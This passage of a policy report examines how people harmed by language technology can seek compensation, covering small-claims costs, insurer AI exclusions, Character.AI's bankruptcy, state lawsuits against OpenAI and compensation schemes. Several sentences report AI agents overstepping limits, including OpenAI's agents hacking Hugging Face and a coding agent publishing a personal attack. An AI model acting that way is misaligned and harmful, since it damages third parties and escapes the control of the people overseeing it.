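- **The full exchange:** the exact question or search, the whole answer, the date and time, and any earlier messages in the chat. A screen recording is harder to fake than a screenshot.
- **The system's details:** the product and model names, and settings such as memory or web search.
- **Every repeat attempt:** including those that produced nothing false, because a selection of bad answers is less convincing.
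- **Evidence of the effect:** messages showing who saw the output and what they did. A job applicant should also keep the advertisement, any notice about software and the rejection, including the time it arrived.

A person with a claim who opens an account to run the tests herself may be accepting an arbitration clause like the one that stopped Jeffery Battle's lawsuit against Microsoft. It is safer to ask somebody else to run them and keep the records.

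### Is a small claim worth the money?

Suppose the woman in Leeds, whose letting agent read a false AI summary about her, claims £1,000 for extra rent and £2,000 for distress and harm to her reputation. Assume that an ordinary lawsuit would cost her £20,000 for lawyers and £8,000 for an expert, and that she would have a 50% chance of winning. English courts usually make the loser pay much of the winner's costs. If she won, she would recover 70% of her costs, or £19,600. If she lost, she would owe the search company £25,000. These costs are modest for a defamation case.

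Assume that in the small claims procedure she would pay £300 in court fees, which the company would repay if she won. If she lost, she might also owe £100 for a witness's expenses. Without a lawyer or an expert, her chance of winning might fall to 40%.

| Route | If she wins | If she loses | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lawsuit, loser pays | −£5,400 | −£53,000 | −£29,200 |
| Ordinary lawsuit, each side pays its own costs | −£25,000 | −£28,000 | −£26,500 |
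| Small claims procedure | +£3,000 | −£400 | +£960 |
| No win, no fee, for a third of the award | +£2,000 | £0 | +£1,000 |

The average result weights each outcome by its probability. Under the English rule, she would lose £5,400 even if she were certain to win, because she could not recover all her costs. At a 50% chance of winning, she would need an award of more than £61,400 to make the ordinary lawsuit worthwhile. The second row shows the usual American rule, under which she would not risk having to pay the company's lawyers but could not recover her own costs.

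Few lawyers would offer the arrangement in the last row, although it looks attractive. A lawyer who paid for the expert would put £28,000 of work and expenses into the case for a 50% chance of a £1,000 fee. To break even, the lawyer would need an award of £168,000. This explains why a bereaved family can find a lawyer to sue OpenAI while a rejected tenant usually can't. The last row also assumes the American rule on costs. In England, a no-win-no-fee agreement doesn't by itself protect a losing claimant from the other side's legal costs, so she would need insurance as well.

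Her best option is therefore the small claims procedure, which is similar to the one Jake Moffatt used against Air Canada. In England and Wales it covers most money claims up to £10,000. She would have to rely on data protection law, because defamation claims normally go to the High Court.

The procedure is cheap partly because it leaves out things she may need. The ordinary disclosure rules don't apply, so she could not use them to get the company's logs. She would need permission to use an expert, and could recover at most £750 of the expert's fee. A judge may also move a complicated case out of small claims, and a search company has a strong reason to argue that a case about AI is complicated. If the case were moved, she would again risk having to pay the company's costs.

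Some claims have better rules on legal fees. Under Title VII, the American employment discrimination statute, workers who win can usually recover reasonable lawyers' fees from the employer, and those who lose rarely have to pay the employer's. A lawyer might therefore take the Ohio applicants' case even though each could expect only about $1,860, especially if they could pool their claims.

### People who can't risk going to court

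Many people have no legal help even for ordinary disputes. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, reported in 2022 that 74% of low-income households had faced at least one civil legal problem in the previous year. For 92% of the problems that substantially affected them, low-income Americans got no legal help or not enough. They didn't seek help for about three quarters of their problems, often because they worried about the cost.

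Surveys of discrimination in Europe show a similar reluctance. In 2024 the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights reported that 47% of the Muslims it surveyed in 13 countries had experienced racial discrimination in the previous five years, and that only 6% of those affected had reported an incident. None of these surveys was about language technology, and they probably understate its effects, because people can only tell an interviewer about problems they have noticed.

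Migrants who bring a lawsuit may risk detention or deportation as well as money. In a 2025 survey by KFF and The New York Times, 41% of immigrants in the United States worried that they or a relative could be detained or deported, up from 26% in 2023. Since January 2025, the federal government has allowed immigration officers to make arrests in or near courthouses.

Judges can offer some protection to people who fear that a claim will expose their immigration status. In *Rivera v. NIBCO*, 23 immigrant women sued a California factory after it gave them a skills test in English and they lost their jobs. The company wanted to question them about their immigration status. In 2004 a federal appeals court upheld an order barring these questions because they would deter people from bringing discrimination claims. The order could not guarantee that immigration officers would leave the women alone,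 and a claimant would normally have to file her case before she could ask for such an order.

Disability can make every stage of a claim slower. A deaf claimant may need an interpreter to consult a lawyer. The ACLU represents D.K., the Deaf woman who complained about Intuit's video interview, but most disabled applicants don't have a national organisation to support them.

Language is another barrier. The Ukrainian refugee whose medicine label an app mistranslated would have to sue in Lithuanian, and she might well use the same app to read the court's letters. Language models can help people without lawyers organise evidence and write a complaint, but they also generate fake legal precedents, and courts in several countries have penalised people for citing these.

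### A defendant in another country

The EU has a simplified procedure for cross-border claims of up to €5,000, but it excludes employment law, defamation and violations of privacy. It would otherwise suit many people harmed by language technology they did not use themselves. A Lithuanian nurse with an excluded claim against a clinic in Poland would have to use the ordinary courts.

A judgment is also worth little if the defendant has no assets where the claimant can enforce it. Large search companies have European offices and bank accounts, but a small American developer may have neither. The SPEECH Act, a 2010 US statute, bars American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment that is inconsistent with the First Amendment or Section 230. A claimant in Leeds could therefore win in a London court against such a developer and collect nothing. She should check where the company keeps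 its assets before she pays a court fee.

### Insurers' AI exclusions

A small company may need its insurance to pay a large award. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. For other kinds of policy, the insurer W.R. Berkley has drafted a much wider exclusion that would apply to claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI.

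Suppose a letting agency with £30,000 in the bank repeats a chatbot's false accusation, and a court orders it to pay £80,000. If the agency's insurance policy has no AI exclusion, the insurer might pay the whole amount. If it has one, the victim gets at most what the agency has. A policy that excludes only generative AI might still cover an error by a simple scoring program, but lawyers could argue for a long time about what counts as generative AI.

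Insurers can absorb one large loss, but they reasonably worry that a fault in a widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once. The exclusions are also optional, and in 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling a policy that covers losses from malfunctioning AI tools. A careful deployer can buy such cover, but the victim has no say in whether it does.

### Confidential settlements

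Most claimants who are paid will probably be paid through settlements, from which other people with claims learn little. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle lawsuits over injuries to young users, including two suicides, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* page. The lawsuits included Megan Garcia's and four related ones. OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* notes that the terms are confidential and that there is no fund from which other families can claim.

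A confidential settlement can suit a bereaved family, who may not want strangers to know what they received for a child's death. But the next family has to negotiate without knowing that amount, and may have to obtain the same internal documents again. A company that faces many similar claims has an advantage because it knows what it paid each time.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Garcia's case was settled and dismissed in October 2026, according to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026). On 12 October, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11, the American procedure in which a bankrupt company reorganises or sells its business under court supervision. Its chief executive blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

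Lawsuits were only part of Character.AI's trouble. The company spent $56.1 million on computing between January and August and was losing $8–9 million a month, according to court documents reported by 404 Media and summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Its monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million. These figures make it hard to argue that compensation claims destroyed an otherwise healthy business.

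A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most private lawsuits against the company. Injured people must then file claims in the bankruptcy case, where lenders with security over the company's assets and the professionals running the case are generally paid first. Injured people usually share what is left with suppliers and other unsecured creditors. If unsecured creditors received ten cents on the dollar, a family with a $1 million claim would get $100,000. The early filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed did not explain how Character.AI would treat the lawsuits.

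Character.AI had more than $50 million in debt when it filed for bankruptcy, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In an auction in early December, Smirks and Pangs won the app, brand and models with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney won a licence and some other assets for $20 million, according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The two bids would bring in $44.7 million in cash, which is less than that debt, although Smirks and Pangs may take over some of it. The court is due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December.

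The company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. Its November contract with Smirks and Pangs, which was then offering $10 million in cash, also required the court to find that the buyer was not liable for "any user interactions" before the sale, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. If the court approves those terms, the chatbot could continue under a new owner, while people it had already harmed could claim only from what remained of the old company.

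Such sales make sense for creditors, because a buyer who inherited unknown lawsuits would offer less, leaving less for every creditor. But they are harsh on people who have not yet connected an injury with the chatbot. The company published *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) on its blog on 5 November, and most objections to the sale were due on 18 November. A non-user harmed by someone else's conversations had little reason to read that blog during those 13 days.

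Claimants can still pursue defendants who are not bankrupt. Garcia sued the company's founders and Google as well as the company, and the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* also names the two founders. In 2024 the Supreme Court held, in a case about the opioid maker Purdue Pharma, that a bankruptcy plan generally can't release such defendants from claims without the claimants' consent. Anyone suing a young AI company therefore has reason to find out early who else designed, financed or supplied the system.

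### Don't all small claimants face this?

Many of these obstacles are not specific to language technology. People with small claims against builders and landlords also face high costs, unfamiliar courts and defendants who run out of money. The technology adds to the cost of suing, but most of that cost would exist without it. If the woman in Leeds didn't need an expert, her average loss in an ordinary lawsuit would fall from £29,200 to £24,000, so suing would still make no sense. Confidential settlements, fear of deportation and bankruptcy also affect claims that don't involve software.

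Problems of awareness and proof are more distinctive. Someone who slips on a wet shop floor knows that she fell and can photograph the floor. A person turned down because of an AI-generated summary may not know that the summary exists, and nobody may be able to reproduce it even a day later. AI exclusions are also specific to this technology.

Language technology also tends to harm people who already find it hard to complain. Speech software that fails to recognize an applicant's accent in a job interview may fail again on the employer's complaints line. A builder's bad work, by contrast, doesn't usually make it harder for the customer to describe the damage. Cheaper courts would help both the customer and the applicant, but the applicant also needs the employer to tell her that it used the software and to keep the recording.

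## What have legislatures, regulators and compensation schemes offered instead?

State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the US states, can sue a company at public expense and demand its records. They don't need a victim who noticed the software, saved a screenshot and found a lawyer. Between June and November 2026, ten of them sued OpenAI, but they have asked for little money that would clearly go to the people harmed.

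### What the state lawsuits ask for

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, filing against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. The state wants damages "on behalf of the people of Florida", according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). Some of its arguments cover people who never used ChatGPT. In the complaint, the office argues that OpenAI must warn of dangers to Floridians even when somebody uses the chatbot in a way the company never intended. It also calls ChatGPT a *public nuisance*, which in Florida law includes anything that harms public health.

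At the end of its complaint, Florida requests orders to stop the practices, penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, damages, and its legal costs. It doesn't list payments to individual victims. Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also wants restitution, which returns money to people who lost it, but that isn't among the listed requests either. A court might still direct some of the damages to individuals, though the family of Tiru Chabba, who died in the Florida State University shooting, would be unwise to drop its own lawsuit in the hope of that.

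Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main accusation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* that the states coordinated but filed separately so that local juries would hear the cases. The states want civil penalties, deletion of data, and orders that could halt tests of advanced models until OpenAI has safeguards. Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) puts the penalties at $5,000 per violation in Idaho, up to $40,000 in Iowa and $50,000 under one Nebraska law. It also reports that Iowa wants reimbursement for harmed consumers.

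Even Iowa's request might not help affected people who don't use ChatGPT. The states rely mainly on consumer protection statutes, such as those of Iowa and Kansas (Carolino, 2026, *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia*). These laws protect people against companies that deceive their customers. A subscriber who paid $20 a month for a year because OpenAI said ChatGPT was safe might get $240 back. But someone attacked by a subscriber never relied on OpenAI's advertising and has no subscription to refund.

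A settlement could still be large. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement of claims by nearly every state over harm to young users, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). But large state settlements often fund public programmes. Most of the money from the national opioid settlements went to state and local governments for treatment and prevention, rather than to bereaved families.

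California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July incident in which the company's agents hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The state wants the court to order changes to how OpenAI does business, according to KLKN-TV's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

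The states' lawsuits could help private claimants indirectly. If the states obtain internal documents about safety testing and those documents become public, a family with its own claim could use them. The lawsuits offer much less to someone harmed by a speech recognition or translation error, because they concentrate on children, suicide, violence, dangerous advice and rogue agents.

### Proposed American laws

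Several proposals would create rights to compensation that people could use themselves. None has become law.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who could claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 | Injured people, probably including non-users, as well as attorneys general |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Third parties harmed by a model's unintended actions |
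| Senators' push on liability | A call for civil and criminal liability | Not settled |
| Florida attorney general's proposal | Proposal for a state law | Victims of crimes in which a chatbot took part |

The AI LEAD Act, proposed by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would declare AI systems to be products and let people sue developers over careless design, missing warnings and dangerous defects. That would settle a question Judge Conway answered only provisionally in the Character.AI case. Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) notes that people still disagree about whether liability standards should apply to AI systems at all.

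The bill's definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury. An American in the position of the woman in Leeds, who lost a flat because of a false AI summary, might therefore have a claim that the EU's product liability rules would not give her. She would still have to sue a large company over about $1,300. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its supporters would have to introduce it again.

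The SAFE AI Act, one of three proposals described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would cover an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer, and perhaps the coding agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer. It less clearly covers a false search summary or a bad transcript, because a company could argue that the system produced text as intended and that a letting agent or employer took the harmful action.

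Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that in the autumn several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI. Their main concern was cyberattacks.

Florida's proposal offers money to victims more directly. The attorney general wants heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors for companies whose chatbots participate in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. Chabba's family might benefit, for example, but a job applicant rejected over a transcription error would not, because the employer has usually committed no crime.

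### Attempts to override state law

State laws on AI rose from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024. Technology companies complain that they can't easily build a different system for each state. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure that July. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

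Trump's order can't cancel a state law by itself, and Congress has not passed an override. If Congress did, AI-specific protections such as Colorado's right to notice and California's ban on blaming an AI system's autonomy would be the most vulnerable. Ordinary defamation and negligence claims would probably survive because they rest on laws that don't single out AI.

There is a reasonable case for one national standard, particularly for small developers. But a federal law that overrode state laws without creating a right to compensation would leave harmed people with less than they have now. The proposals reviewed in *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) concentrated on AI development and exempted state governments' purchases, so states could still decide what recourse to give people harmed by the states' own systems.

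### Which harms have remedies attached?

Gaikwad and colleagues examined 49 documents on AI governance from 19 US states, including laws, bills, executive orders and plans. They also interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council. For each harm that North Carolina's documents named, they asked whether the state only mentioned the harm, tracked it, gave people somewhere to complain, or provided for enforcement and correction.

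Remedies became weaker as blame moved from individual wrongdoers towards institutions. A 2024 law makes it a crime to create AI-generated sexual images of identifiable children. It also lets people depicted in realistic private images sue for damages and have the images destroyed. That was the only AI-specific enforcement provision in effect. A bill on deepfakes would let victims sue, but it would also protect developers when a professional, such as a lawyer, makes an error using their product, leaving only the professional answerable to the client.

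People harmed by the state's own AI systems have the least recourse. North Carolina tells its agencies to notify people whom an AI system may affect, but says its policy creates no enforceable right. Its plan for AI in benefits decisions keeps a person in charge of the final decision but gives claimants no new way to complain. They keep their ordinary right to appeal, which is harder to use if they don't know that AI was involved.

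The documents are most specific about children and, in passages on fraud, older people. The state offers programmes such as training to rural residents, people on low incomes and others with unequal access to technology, but no individual right to complain. One council member said "the average North Carolinian" was missing from the discussions, and another heard more from vendors than from constituents.

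The study mostly describes one state, since 31 of the documents came from North Carolina and each of the other 18 states supplied only one report. Gaikwad and colleagues also don't claim that intent explains the pattern. Still, the lawsuits against OpenAI fit the pattern, with child victims, a wealthy defendant and an accusation of deliberate deception. Politicians have a much less dramatic story to tell when a benefits office buys a poor translation system.

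Rights that depend on the executive can disappear quickly. In 2024 the federal government told its agencies to notify people about certain AI uses and let them opt out. A replacement policy in April 2025 dropped both requirements but kept the government's list of its own AI systems.

### The EU's abandoned liability directive

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to accompany the new Product Liability Directive. It dealt with claims based on fault, such as negligence. Without creating a new right to damages, it would have made existing national rights easier to use in two ways.

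A court could have ordered the developer or deployer of a high-risk system to hand over evidence once the claimant had made her case plausible. If the company refused, the court would presume that it had broken the duty in question. The second change concerned the link between a company's carelessness and the system's wrong output. A court could presume this link if the claimant established three things:

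- The company had broken a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- The breach had probably influenced the output.
- The output had caused her loss.

The company could then try to disprove the link. If the system was not high-risk, the presumption would apply only when the link was excessively difficult to prove.

Suppose the vendor of the transcription software in Vilnius had broken a duty to test it with Polish accents. If the nurse proved that breach and showed that she lost the job because of the words "one year", the court could have presumed that the missing tests led to the transcription error. She would not have needed an expert to reconstruct why the software misheard her. The proposal also covered any kind of damage that national law compensates, so it could have helped her claim her lost salary, which the Product Liability Directive excludes. But she would still have had to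 prove the breach and pay for a lawsuit.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Stanciuc describes the decision as part of the Commission's campaign to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. Axel Voss, the German centre-right member who had led Parliament's work on the directive, objected.

The argument returned to Parliament on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. She wants a new law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook and that parts of it are not yet in force. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's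 head of technology policy, has also said that the Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

Van Sparrentak's comparison is weaker than it sounds, because EU law already makes manufacturers pay when a charger injures somebody and will treat software the same way from 9 December. Her point about testing is better, because the product rules apply to products on the market and may not help someone harmed by a model that its developer is still testing.

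Kokalari has a fair point about timing, since companies haven't yet operated under the full AI Act or the new product rules. Waiting would show how well these laws work, but neither was written to compensate people for lost jobs.

### What two government scandals paid

Two of the largest compensation efforts for automated government decisions followed scandals in the Netherlands and Australia. The Dutch software scored benefit applications for risk and the Australian system did simple arithmetic, so neither used language technology. They are still useful models because both governments had to compensate very large numbers of people who had not chosen the system.

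From about 2005 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters. Its risk software used nationality as one criterion. Once officials investigated a family, they could demand back a full year's benefits over a small mistake, such as a missing signature. Some parents owed tens of thousands of euros. Appeals seldom helped, because the highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

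In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of about 230 families and recommended compensation, but he couldn't force the authority to pay. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and a few members of parliament kept investigating. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month, having promised every recognised victim at least €30,000. Almost 70,000 people applied, and officials recognised roughly 40,000 of them as victims.

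Families received the flat payment without having to prove every loss. Those who had lost more, such as a house or a business, could ask for a fuller assessment, and many waited years for one. The estimated cost rose from about €500 million to more than €5 billion.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which started in 2015, took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she claimed benefits. Her yearly income was A$26,000, so the system treated her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. It then calculated that she had been overpaid, and she had to prove otherwise with old payslips.

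In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that such debts had no legal basis. The government neither appealed the rulings nor stopped the scheme, and other people didn't learn of the decisions because they were not published. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme that year but did not challenge its legality. Volunteers and journalists collected people's stories, and Victoria Legal Aid supported a court challenge by Deanna Amato. The government conceded her case in November 2019.

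By then the government had demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million, which it began repaying in 2020. A class action settlement in 2021 added A$112 million, or less than A$300 for each of about 394,000 people before legal costs. After a royal commission exposed what officials had known, the government agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million.

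The two schemes show that governments can compensate people in large numbers, but only after long delays and heavy public pressure. The claimants also had advantages that most victims of language technology lack. Each family or benefit claimant had received a demand for money from a government that kept a record of it and couldn't go bankrupt. A public body that uses language software could keep similar records. The Home Office, for instance, should be able to identify every asylum applicant whose interview it summarised with AI. It would be much harder to find everyone who lost a flat because of a search summary.

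### Who would pay a claim for £1,000?

Governments already have several ways to compensate people that don't depend on a scandal. They cover accidents, financial services and road traffic, and each could apply to language technology. The woman in Leeds is a good test of them because she didn't use the system, suffered no physical injury and lost only £1,000 in rent. Suppose she has found the false summary and knows that the letting agent read it.

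| Design | What it would change for her | Would she get her £1,000? |
|---|---|---|
| No-fault fund | She would not have to prove carelessness | Only if the fund covered financial loss |
| Compulsory insurance | A company that owed her money could pay | Only if she first won or settled a claim |
| Ombudsman | She could complain free of charge, without a lawyer | Probably, if non-users could complain and decisions were binding |
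| Reversed burden of proof | The company would have to disprove fault or causation | Possibly, if she was willing to go to court |

A *no-fault fund* pays people for a defined kind of harm without requiring proof that anyone was careless. The United States has one for vaccine injuries, funded by a tax of 75 cents for each disease a vaccine dose prevents. It can decide many claims using a list of recognised injuries and the time within which symptoms of each must appear. New Zealand's public scheme for accidents is broader, but it mainly covers physical injury. A fund that copied it would pay the patient who took an overdose because of a mistranslated label, but not the nurse or the woman in Leeds.

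A fund could cover lost rent and wages, but its staff would have to decide whether the agent would have refused her anyway. Checking this could cost more than £1,000. It would be cheaper to pay a fixed sum, perhaps £500, for a proven false statement that reached a decision-maker, although this would overpay some people and underpay others. A flat levy would charge careful developers as much as careless ones, so the fund should charge more to companies whose systems lead to more valid claims.

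*Compulsory insurance* is better suited to large losses. It would protect the victim of a letting agency that has £30,000 and owes £80,000, as long as the law stopped insurers from excluding harm caused by AI. Britain requires drivers to have insurance, and insurers jointly fund a body that compensates the victims of uninsured drivers. A similar arrangement could help people harmed by a developer that later goes bankrupt. Insurance wouldn't help the woman in Leeds prove her claim, and the search company from which she would seek £1,000 can easily pay.

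A *reversed burden of proof* would help her more, though not enough to justify an ordinary lawsuit. If it raised her chance of winning in the small claims procedure from 40% to 70%, the average value of her claim would roughly double, from £960 to £1,980. She would still need the time and confidence to take a search company to court. The rule could also be unfair to a small deployer without access to the developer's records, so it would work best if the company holding the evidence also had to produce it.

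An ombudsman offers her the best chance. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service investigates complaints for free and can order firms to pay for financial loss and distress. Its decision binds the firm if the complainant accepts it. Most complainants are customers, but people can also complain about a credit reference agency that holds information about them, even if they never did business with it. A search company that publishes summaries about private individuals is in a similar position to that agency.

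For a claim this small, the company might well pay before an investigation starts, since answering the complaint could cost it more. That incentive could attract weak or invented complaints, perhaps in large numbers now that chatbots can write them. The ombudsman would need to reject obviously unfounded ones quickly and without charging the company. It would also need the power to make binding decisions, which the Dutch ombudsman lacked.

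None of the four designs would help someone who never finds out about the false summary. An ombudsman could reduce this problem. If it found, after one complaint, that a search company had combined information about two people with the same name, it could order the company to look for other cases of the same fault and notify the people affected, much as Australia used its own files to identify whom to repay. The company would have to keep records of what it had published about strangers, so the law would have to limit how long the company kept those records and what else it could use them for.
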